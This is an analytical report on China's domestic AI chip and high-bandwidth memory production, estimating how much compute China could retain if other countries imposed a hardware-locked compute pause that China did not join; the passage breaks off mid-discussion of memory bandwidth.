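# China's domestic AI chip production and the limits of a compute pause that excludes China

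## A compute pause, and why China's chip supply limits it

A compute pause is a proposed emergency measure that would slow AI development by idling most of the specialized chips used to train and run AI systems. "Compute" means the computing power available for that work. A government could order its data centers to shut down, but several proposals go further and build a switch into the chip, which would stop working unless it kept receiving permission to run. The switch would affect only chips that contain it, and China, which designs and manufactures its own AI chips, could decline to include it. How much computing power would remain in use if most countries switched off their AI chips and China did not take part?

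Whether a compute pause can work without China depends mostly on how many processors China's factories can make, how much memory they can pair with them, and what foreign hardware the country already holds. How much computing power China could have before the pause fails depends on the aim of the pause, and one proposal states that aim in numbers.

### Buterin's soft pause

The numbers come from Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* (2025). Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, uses "d/acc" to mean speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack and spread power instead of concentrating it. Critics in the AI safety community had objected that superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, so someone would also have to hold back the dangerous work. In January 2025 Buterin responded by considering what regulation he would support if the risk were high and time were short.

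He preferred to begin with legal liability for the people who use, deploy or develop AI systems. If that proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to impose a soft pause, which would cut available compute by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thought the delay would be very valuable because a year of wartime effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

The lock would be a small trusted module that manufacturers build into new AI hardware for industrial use, but not into consumer devices. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would issue digital signatures, and a chip would keep running only if its module received valid signatures from all three. Any one body could therefore start a pause by withholding its signature, and locked chips everywhere would stop within about a week.

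Authorization would also be all or nothing, because Buterin's signatures would not name a device and a set that unlocked one chip would unlock every other. If signatures named particular devices, the signers could keep a favored laboratory or army running while everyone else stopped. He added that chips could require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would make it harder to give them privately to one user. A shutdown by legal order could be applied selectively, and he expected it to drift toward exemptions for militaries.

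Buterin deliberately stopped short of 100% so that the scheme would not have to police laptops. He thought a 10- to 100-fold drop in compute could decide whether people managed to stop a runaway AI. He also called the pause a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. When US senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a halt to building large AI data centers, Buterin again argued for an emergency pause button, which he said would be better than slowing down now, according to Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*.

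Nobody has built such a system. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and placed off-switches inside the chip among those that still need research and development. Ansari ranked control by several signatories lower, as speculative. It has no prototype, and designers haven't settled basic questions such as what happens when a signatory fails to respond. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms of this class would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carry them. Throughout that time and for some years afterward, older chips without the module would run whether or not anyone signed.

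### Countries that stay outside

Buterin wrote little about countries that do not join, and he did not consider a large one with its own chip industry. He liked the 90–99% target partly because it would avoid forcing harsh measures on small countries, which is reasonable as long as their chips fit within the remaining few percent. He mentioned China when discussing Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept a cap on its machines. Buterin found that risky and preferred limits on "an equal footing", reached through cooperation. In an earlier passage about slowing technology in general, he warned that whoever cheats most will get ahead.

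When a critic called the plan naive without military enforcement, Buterin conceded that the task was daunting but thought it easier than other kinds of pause, according to the crypto news site Coinlive. He argued that governments would make the important decisions before the crisis, and that a defector would then have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation. This is a good argument about a country whose data centers are full of locked chips, but it fails for a country whose factories already make unlocked ones and can keep producing them.

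A pause without China therefore departs from Buterin's design, and he would not welcome it. Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) attacks plans in which a small group of safety-minded AI companies races ahead and then acts for everyone, and it expresses sympathy for Chinese laboratories that publish their models. A pause without China still needs analysis, because the cooperation he hopes for may fail. The lock is installed at the factory, and as of 2023 three companies dominated the most advanced processor manufacturing: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Ansari holds that every scheme for governing AI through hardware depends on that concentration, and notes that China is investing heavily to escape it. The assessments Ansari collects disagree about China's progress. One puts self-sufficiency years if not decades away, while another describes Chinese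 chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs.

### The parts of an AI chip

Engineers use "chip" to mean either a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, or the finished device that holds several dies. The distinction matters for China because different companies make the parts, and each has its own shortages. This description of the parts follows a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

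The processor die does the arithmetic. Its main manufacturer in China is SMIC, the country's leading foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so designers who want more speed put two or more side by side. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025, has two dies of roughly 665 square millimeters each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 square millimeters each.

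A fast processor is wasted if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only recently begun to produce HBM in quantity. The processor and memory sit on an interposer, usually a plain slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which gives them thousands of very short connections. The whole assembly is called a package. Nvidia's Blackwell package, for example, contains two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks. Assembly can also fail, and the working dies in a failed package are lost.

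US export controls have restricted China's access to nearly all of this. In October 2022 and again in October 2023, the Commerce Department limited sales to China of AI chips above set performance thresholds. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest circuits. The United States added controls on HBM in December 2024, effective January 2025, after Chinese firms had spent months stockpiling it.

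### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches about 1,000 trillion, or roughly half an H100e. Huawei's older Ascend 910C does not support the 8-bit floating-point format, so Epoch compares 16-bit speeds, where the H100 reaches 989 trillion. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses a range of 780 to 800 trillion for the 910C, or about 0.8 H100e. The 950 therefore scores lower than the 910C, and it contains only about 60% as much processor silicon.

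Huawei trails Nvidia by much more in computing power than in number of chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, or about one for every four. In H100 equivalents (H100e), the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

An H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic performance. Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 that get the same score because they use the same processor dies, but one has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and the other has 4. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes arithmetic as only part of what matters. The choice of measure can change comparisons considerably. For the chips that Huawei could build in 2026 using only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead is nearly 200-fold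 in arithmetic and 71-fold in memory bandwidth.

Software has the opposite effect, because Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's and its chips probably deliver a smaller share of their peak speed in practice. H100e figures therefore tend to overstate what Ascend chips can do in a large training run. But they may understate the faster-memory version of the 950 in inference (running finished models), where memory speed is often the limit. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips. H100e remains the practical unit for adding up a whole country's hardware, because manufacturers and analysts report peak speeds more consistently than other measures.

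### From parts to usable compute

An AI chip needs all of its parts at once, so the scarcest one sets the year's output:

finished chips per year = the smallest of (processor dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory ÷ memory per chip) and (packaging capacity)

Each quantity counts only working units, after the losses at that stage. A country with enough good dies for a million chips, enough memory for 400,000 and enough packaging capacity for 800,000 can finish only 400,000 chips. A new processor factory would not raise that total, but more memory would, until output reached the packaging limit of 800,000. Western producers also face competition for parts. The Washington think tank IFP points out that, if supply is tight, making older Nvidia chips for China would mean fewer new ones for the United States and its allies, because both use much of the same HBM, processor and packaging capacity.

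The rule counts parts bought in earlier years as well as new ones, so a company working through a stockpile can for a while finish more chips than its suppliers could sustain. Designers can also work around a shortage. One version of the Ascend 950 probably uses a cheaper, slower memory related to LPDDR, the kind common in phones, instead of scarce HBM. Epoch AI, which regards HBM as the tightest constraint on Huawei in 2026, notes that Huawei could also put less memory beside each processor, but that this would use more processor dies per unit of memory and could move the bottleneck to SMIC. The limit applies to China as a whole. Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers want the same memory, so a larger share for Huawei means fewer chips from them.

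The compute China could use during a pause consists of the chips already installed when the pause begins, plus those that come online while it lasts, minus those that fail or fall out of use. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, or 710,000 over the two years, before counting any foreign chips. Some of that compute may not be in use. Epoch AI cautions that chips appear in its shipment data before they are deployed, that some may never reach a data center, and that older ones depreciate.

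New chips would also keep arriving for some time after any decision to pause. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend chip, so much of what China completed in the first months of a pause would already have been in production when the pause began. Over one or two years, the stock of locked chips elsewhere would stay the same size while China's stock grew.

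### Training in China and the depth of the pause

China's chip supply limits a pause in two ways, which need separate calculations. The first concerns how large a model China could train on its own. The size of a training run is its total number of operations, which is the product of the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. Chips add to this total only if they are available for the run and connected well enough to work on one model. A hundred thousand Ascend chips add little if they are scattered among small data centers or already in use running models for customers.

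Every chip that keeps running during the pause is residual compute, whatever its task or location, including old unlocked chips inside the participating countries. If a share *s* of the world's compute escapes the lock, the pause can cut compute by at most 1 − *s*. A 90% cut therefore requires that no more than 10% escape, and a 99% cut no more than 1%. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100e. One percent of 15 million is 150,000 H100e, less than a third of what Huawei made in 2025.

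The size of a cut in computing power does not by itself determine whether China could train a frontier model. China might have enough chips to defeat a 99% target but still be unable to assemble and run a cluster that could train one. A pause might also reach 95% and leave China with one very large cluster, free to work on a single model for two years while every rival stood idle. Buterin wanted to gain time before the most dangerous systems arrived, which makes China's training capacity important, and to deny a runaway system computing power, which makes every running chip important.

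## How SMIC makes the processor dies, and how many it can make

SMIC makes Huawei's processor dies without the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC uses to print its most advanced chips. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 for EUV. Both types use light to print patterns on a wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and the longer wavelength prints a coarser pattern. SMIC compensates by patterning the same layer several times. This has allowed its chips to keep getting denser, but the extra steps cause defects and take up factory time, which both reduce the number of dies China can make.

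### Printing fine lines with DUV machines

The simplest way to pattern a layer twice is to print every other line, then shift the pattern and expose the wafer again to print the lines in between. The second exposure has to land within a few nanometers of the right place. For layers with the most closely spaced lines, chipmakers prefer a method that depends less on alignment. The machine prints widely spaced ridges, and the factory coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the ridges' sides, and then removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls in place of each ridge, so the layer has twice as many lines as the machine printed. Repeating the procedure with the walls as ridges gives four times as many. Further exposures cut the lines to length.

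SMIC appears to use both double and quadruple patterning. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports measurements from the research firm SemiAnalysis's teardown of a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. The fins that form the transistors are about 32 nanometers apart, consistent with a printed pattern of 128 nanometers divided by four. The lowest layer of wiring has a spacing of 32.5 nanometers and also needs quadruple patterning, while double patterning is enough for the two layers above it. TSMC's N6, a process of similar density that uses some EUV, needs no quadruple patterning in its wiring. SMIC's 32.5-nanometer spacing is tighter than the 36 nanometers in Intel's latest processors, but Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison cherry-picked because the other layers also limit how tightly a designer can pack a chip.

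Each extra round of patterning takes machine time that could have gone to another wafer, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers. It also requires more masks and adds another chance for a misaligned pattern or stray particle to ruin a die. In April 2025, TrendForce's *Huawei's Ascend 920 Reportedly Set for 2H25* (2025) relayed doubts in the Taiwanese press that chips made with SMIC's newest process could match American AI chips on cost, because multiple patterning would probably lower yield and efficiency.

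### SMIC's nodes against TSMC's

Process names such as "7 nm" no longer correspond to the size of any part of a chip, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. SMIC calls its successive 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3.

| Node | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | In production; Ascend 910C |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | In production; Ascend 950 |
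| SMIC N+4 | about 138 | Projected; probably the Ascend 970 in late 2028 |
| SMIC N+5 | about 164 | Projected |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | In production; an older node |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | In production; Nvidia's Rubin |

The N+2 figure follows from the teardown, which found that the basic cells of an N+3 chip are about a tenth shorter and a tenth narrower than those of N+2. Ahmad and Wagner estimated the N+4 and N+5 figures from how much further shrinking they thought possible. SMIC has not announced either.

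TechInsights, another company that takes chips apart, found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 is significantly less scaled than the leading commercial 5 nm processes. Some of the people quoted in news reports are therefore being generous when they describe it as comparable to 5 nm technology. N+4 would reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm node, but it would require quadruple patterning on one or two more wiring layers, and Ahmad and Wagner expect the step to be harder than the last one and leave less margin for error. N+5 would probably require SMIC to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

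TSMC also plans to advance, with a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029, and Epoch AI expects it to keep roughly a twofold lead over SMIC in density throughout. There is also a gap in power efficiency. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, and an Apple core that draws 1 watt outperforms it by 20% on integer work, although Ahmad and Wagner attribute some of that difference to Huawei's core designs.

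SMIC's move from N+3 to N+4 increases the number of transistors on a wafer by only about a fifth. If China's output of AI processors is to grow several-fold before 2030, most of the growth will have to come from more wafers and fewer defects.

### Yield and the size of the die

A large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. If defects fall at random over the wafer, the share of dies with none is

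Y = exp(−A × D)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the average number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives an example based on the Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 mm². It assumes that 70% of these dies work. The 70% is an illustration, since SMIC does not publish its yields.

Solving for *D* gives −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm², or about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that defect density, the yield for a 400 mm² die would be exp(−4 × 0.26), or about 35%. It would fall to 18% at 665 mm² and 12% at 800 mm², which is close to the largest die a lithography machine can print.

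According to Epoch AI, Huawei probably gave the Ascend 950 smaller dies than the 910C to improve yield. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 177 dies of 400 mm² if none were lost at the edge. The usual correction for edge loss lowers that to about 143. At a 35% yield, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s at two dies each. Making a million Ascend 950s a year would then take 40,000 wafers, or about 3,300 wafer starts a month.

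| Die area | Illustrative yield | Candidate dies per wafer | Good dies per wafer | Wafer starts a month for 1 million two-die chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 143 | 50 | about 3,300 |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 18% | 80 | 14 | about 12,000 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 | about 21,000 |

These figures exclude packaging losses. If one package in five failed, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips, making a million finished 950s would require about 4,100 wafer starts a month.

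The 950 is slower than the 910C, at about 0.5 H100e per chip against 0.8, but on these assumptions a wafer of 950 dies yields about 12.5 H100e, while a wafer of 910C dies yields less than 6. This comparison assumes the same defect density for both chips, but the 950 uses the newer N+3 process, which has more steps and may still have more defects.

### What is known about actual yields

The few published yields for Ascend chips come from unnamed industry sources or market researchers. In 2024, Asia Financial's *Four of Five Huawei AI Chips Defective as US Sanctions Bite* cited a TrendForce yield of 20% for the Ascend 910B. The 910B contains one die, and the 910C contains two of the same kind. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for the 910C. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that this yield made the Ascend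 line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60%.

It is unclear what these percentages measure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* notes that if four dies in five are "defective", Huawei might still be able to sell many of them with some cores switched off or at a lower speed. It also doubts that the true yield was as low as 20%, because production would then make no financial sense. A figure for the 910C could also refer to finished packages, which can fail for reasons unrelated to SMIC's wafers.

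If both numbers do describe 665 mm² dies, the illustrative 18% is close to the older figure of 20% and well below the newer one of 40%. A 20% yield at that size implies 38% at 400 mm², and a 40% yield implies 58%. At 58%, the requirement for a million 950s would fall to about 2,000 wafer starts a month. The 950's yield could also be lower. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* put the yield at SMIC for Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival in AI chips, at about 20%. If the 950's dies did no better, a million chips would take close to 6,000 wafer starts a month. The requirement is therefore somewhere between 2,000 and 6,000 wafer starts a month, which is small compared with most estimates of SMIC's capacity.

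### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to make denser chips without a better process by stacking processor layers on top of one another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Huawei (2026) announced in May that this would give its high-end chips the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Other companies already stack memory on a processor, or put a processor on top of a die that handles communication. Huawei wants to split a single block of processor circuitry between two layers, which is a much harder engineering problem, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. The factory makes the layers on separate wafers and joins them by hybrid bonding, which fuses the copper contacts of one wafer to those of the other. Some signals then travel a short distance between layers instead of a long path across the die, so the chip can run faster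 or use less power.

The first folded chip is a phone processor, the two-layer Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei unveiled in a folding phone in September 2026 (TechNode, *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, 2026). The cheapest of the Mate 90 phones that followed in October still has a Kirin 9030 (Chu, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, 2026).

Huawei's density claim can mislead because the company counts the transistors in all layers but divides by the area of one. Using a measure closer to the one in the table of nodes, Ahmad and Wagner put Huawei's roadmap at 215 million transistors per mm² by 2030 and 295 million in 2031. Counted in the same way, AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI chip due in 2026, already reaches about 460 million.

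Huawei's roadmap has no folded Ascend before the 990 in 2030. One obstacle is yield. A factory that bonds whole wafers cannot choose which dies to pair, so a stack works only if the dies in both layers are good. At the illustrative defect density, about half of the stacks made from 137 mm² phone dies would work, compared with about 12% at 400 mm² and between 1% and 2% at 800 mm². Bonding dies that have already passed a test would avoid much of this loss, but the bonding itself can fail.

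Heat is another obstacle, because the inner layer of a stack is hard to cool and an Ascend chip draws several hundred watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor. Even in the small Kirin, Huawei folds only the most critical parts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to spend several generations of phones, which sell in the tens of millions, learning to run the bonding line before it tries to fold a large AI die.

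LogicFolding would help the speed of each chip more than China's total compute. SMIC has to pattern every layer, so stacking puts more transistors on each chip but no more on each wafer, and may well yield fewer per wafer after losses in bonding. If both layers of a phone chip were full-size 137 mm² dies, the folded version would need nearly three times as many wafers as a flat one. Huawei's partial folding should need fewer wafers than that, but the company's first phones with folded chips are adding to the demand for wafers just when its AI chips need more of them.

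### SMIC's capacity and its customers

SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that SMIC could start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, and the paper forecast that SMIC would no longer be limiting Huawei's production by the end of 2025. It also said that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month, which must be a mistake, since that many wafers have room for only about 1.6 million dies of 665 mm². Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives a more plausible figure of several million chips a year.

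Later estimates are much lower. According to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, people briefed on the national expansion plan told Nikkei Asia that China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. One of them mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030, but industry sources doubted that China could expand so quickly without foreign tools. UBS put Chinese capacity at 28 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* concluded that 7 nm capacity must be considerably lower.

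The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. Patel and his co-authors estimated how much the installed machines could process, while Nikkei's sources described output, and a new line can take a long time to reach full production. But the news from 2026 fits the lower figures better. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called that capacity a more immediate constraint on China than chip design. According to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, SMIC reported in August that its factories, old and new lines together, had run at 93.7% of capacity in the previous quarter, and it was raising prices.

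AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026) quotes Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, as saying that advanced capacity in China "remains very limited" and that phones and Ascend chips draw on the same supply. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, had said in September that capacity constraints kept the supply of Ascend 950s below domestic demand. Xu could as easily have been referring to memory as to processors. Yu's remark is less likely to be about memory, because he was discussing the production of phone processors.

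The wafer calculation offers a rough test of the two sets of estimates. If Huawei wants dies for 1.5 million Ascend 950s and 40 million phones in a year, then at the illustrative yields the AI chips would take about 5,000 wafer starts a month and the phones about 10,000. If SMIC can start only 20,000 a month, about 5,000 are left for everyone else, and Yu's complaint makes sense. If SMIC can start 60,000, Huawei would be using a quarter of them and should have no trouble getting more, unless yields are far worse than assumed or other customers take a great deal. The evidence seems to support only a rough estimate of late 2026 capacity, between 20,000 and 60,000 wafer starts a month and probably in the lower half of that range.

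Phone chips have small dies, which yield well, and Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that they made better business sense for SMIC than large AI dies. Central and local governments also help decide how much capacity each designer gets, according to KrASIA, with Huawei first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head and several smaller companies. A government that wanted more AI chips could shift wafers away from phones. Patel and colleagues argue that China would lose little, since Xiaomi and Oppo can still have their phone processors made at TSMC. In the example above, giving up the 40 million phone chips would free enough wafers for about 3 million more Ascend 950s a year.

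### Hua Hong and Huawei's own factories

SMIC is no longer the only Chinese company with a 7 nm-class process. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, used to make only older types of chip but now has one too. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on the government's orders, and Huawei has given it technical help. The volumes are small so far. *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, from heise online, gives a figure of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Even 3,000 a month would be enough for nearly a million Ascend 950s a year, by the calculation above.

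Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues cited reports that factories they believe Huawei owns and operates could together out-produce SMIC by 2026. There is little sign that this has happened. The Huawei-linked companies that KrASIA names are at an earlier stage. PengXinWei runs research and pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023, was still preparing to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Yu would also have little reason to complain about scarce capacity in the autumn of 2026 if Huawei's own factories produced as much as SMIC. These factories matter more for 2027 and after, when a pause lasting one or two years might still be in force.

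In an emergency, China could in principle use every advanced wafer for AI chips. At the illustrative yield, 20,000 wafer starts a month would give 12 million good dies a year, enough for 6 million Ascend 950s, or about 3 million H100e. With 60,000 wafer starts a month, the total would be about 9 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's actual output in 2026 at 880,000. Phones and other processors account for some of the difference, but even with all the dies, Huawei could not finish anything like 6 million chips because it would not have enough memory for them.

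## High-bandwidth memory, the scarcest part

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, but is much harder to manufacture. China has plenty of DRAM. CXMT, its largest memory maker, will have nearly as much wafer capacity as the American company Micron by the end of 2026. But to turn DRAM into HBM, a factory has to make dies good enough to stack, grind them very thin and join eight or more of them so that every one still works. In 2026 Chinese companies were doing this only in small quantities and with heavy losses.

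### How a factory builds a stack

The factory begins with a wafer of DRAM dies, etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between the layers of the finished stack. The factory tests the dies, glues the wafer to a carrier to keep it from breaking, grinds it down to about 50 micrometers and cuts it into separate dies. A machine then stacks the dies that passed on a base die, which connects the stack to the outside, and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps. Finally, the factory tests the whole stack.

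Each step ruins some of the product. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to meet stricter electrical requirements, so more of them fail the first test. Thinned dies crack and warp, and bonds fail or separate under heat. An intact stack can also be too slow. SemiAnalysis' *ISSCC 2026 Nvidia and Broadcom CPO* explains that small timing differences between the dies add up as the stack grows taller. Samsung has added circuits to its newest HBM to measure and correct these differences.

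*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM pass their test and that 70% of the stacks built from them work, for an overall yield of about 25%. CXMT has to test the dies before stacking them, because only about one in 4,400 stacks of untested dies would contain eight good ones.

Testing cannot prevent losses during stacking, because each new layer can ruin the layers already in place. If each layer succeeds with probability *q*, a stack of *n* layers works with probability *q*ⁿ. A yield of 70% at eight layers implies a *q* of about 95.6%. At the same *q*, the yield would fall to 59% for twelve layers and 49% for sixteen, and every failed stack would waste more good dies. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have more trouble with each layer of a taller stack, so its yield at twelve layers is probably below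 59%.

### The planned expansion

HBM comes in generations (HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and now HBM4), each moving data faster than the last. According to Notebookcheck, a typical HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, each running at 9.6 gigabits per second, for a total bandwidth of about 1.2 terabytes per second. It holds 24 gigabytes with eight layers or 36 with twelve. CXMT has been trying to produce eight-layer HBM3, but Wang and colleagues thought in June 2026 that it might skip that generation and concentrate on HBM3E, which customers would prefer by 2027.

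They forecast that CXMT will devote a rapidly growing share of its wafers to HBM:

| End of year | Wafer starts a month for HBM | All DRAM wafer starts a month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

The growth in total capacity is believable, because CXMT has expanded that quickly before. CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* puts CXMT's capacity at 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 and 290,000 at the end of 2025, somewhat above the figure in the table. The HBM column is more speculative, because it assumes that CXMT will solve its technical problems and that the Chinese government will press it to make HBM when other products are more profitable.

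XMC, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, is also starting to produce HBM. Epoch AI models XMC's output as a tenth of CXMT's, with all of it going to Huawei. It also assumes that XMC's HBM is good enough for the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's current AI chip with faster memory, which needs HBM3 or a later generation.

### From wafers to Ascend chips

Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. It assumes each chip carries 96 gigabytes of memory in four eight-layer stacks of 24 gigabytes, which suit CXMT better than the twelve-layer stacks of the 144-gigabyte version.

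Timing makes a large difference to this estimate. CXMT would reach 30,000 wafer starts a month only at the end of the year, and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend, so wafers started after July do not count toward 2026. Epoch AI calculates that these two adjustments together reduce the year's output by a factor of four. The rest of the conversion goes roughly as follows:

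| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers at the year-end rate | 30,000 × 12 | 360,000 |
| Wafers that count toward 2026 chips | ÷ 4 | 90,000 |
| Good dies | × 500 dies per wafer × 35% | 15.8 million |
| Good CXMT stacks | ÷ 8 layers × 70% | 1.38 million |
| Stacks for Huawei | 75% of CXMT's, plus XMC's tenth | 1.17 million |
| Finished 950DTs | ÷ 4 stacks × 80% packaging yield | about 235,000 |

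The timing, Huawei's 75% share and XMC's tenth are Epoch AI's assumptions for 2026. The 80% is Epoch AI's packaging yield for earlier Ascend chips, and the other two yields come from Wang and colleagues. The 500 dies per wafer is this report's assumption and implies a die of about 125 square millimeters. Epoch AI may have used a different combination, but its total is consistent with a yield of around 25%.

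At half an H100e each, 240,000 chips amount to 120,000 H100e. Huawei made more than four times as much compute in 2025, when it could use foreign memory.

### Production in late 2026

The estimate depends on CXMT having started about 90,000 HBM wafers by the end of July 2026, and later reporting makes that doubtful. In January, CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 that year and had sent samples to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. CXMT had aimed to launch in the first half of the year, but Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the company had not yet placed any orders for mass production.

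At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. The company planned to expand in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*.

According to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in October that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months, and one said that in tests the memory had performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. This supports the 25% yield in the calculation above but not the number of wafers. A wafer started in November 2026 would not be part of a working Ascend until about April 2027. On November 25, Downing (2026), in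 *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

Downing also reported that Huawei was shipping its own HBM, without naming the source. Huawei calls the 950DT's memory HiZQ 2.0 and has not said who makes the dies. CXMT may make them, since Wang and colleagues expect it to produce a custom, non-standard HBM with Huawei. If CXMT has been making this memory all year, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 could be about right even though CXMT does not sell standard HBM in quantity. The source could also be XMC or another Chinese factory, or Huawei could be putting its own name on foreign memory from its stockpile.

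The figure of 240,000 chips is therefore better treated as a high estimate for 2026 than a middle one. In 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, which now looks too high. If the expansion is running a year late, China's own HBM would support only about 120,000 H100e of Ascend chips in 2027. That delay would matter a great deal in a pause beginning that year, once Huawei had used up its foreign memory.

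### What Huawei gives up by using cheaper memory

Huawei has found a way to make AI chips without HBM. The Ascend 950PR, the version of the 950 with slower memory, probably uses memory similar to the LPDDR in phones. Epoch AI points to a purported photograph of the chip in which the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The chip has as much memory as the older Ascend 910C, 128 gigabytes, but half its bandwidth.

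Bandwidth matters much more in some kinds of work than in others. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again.

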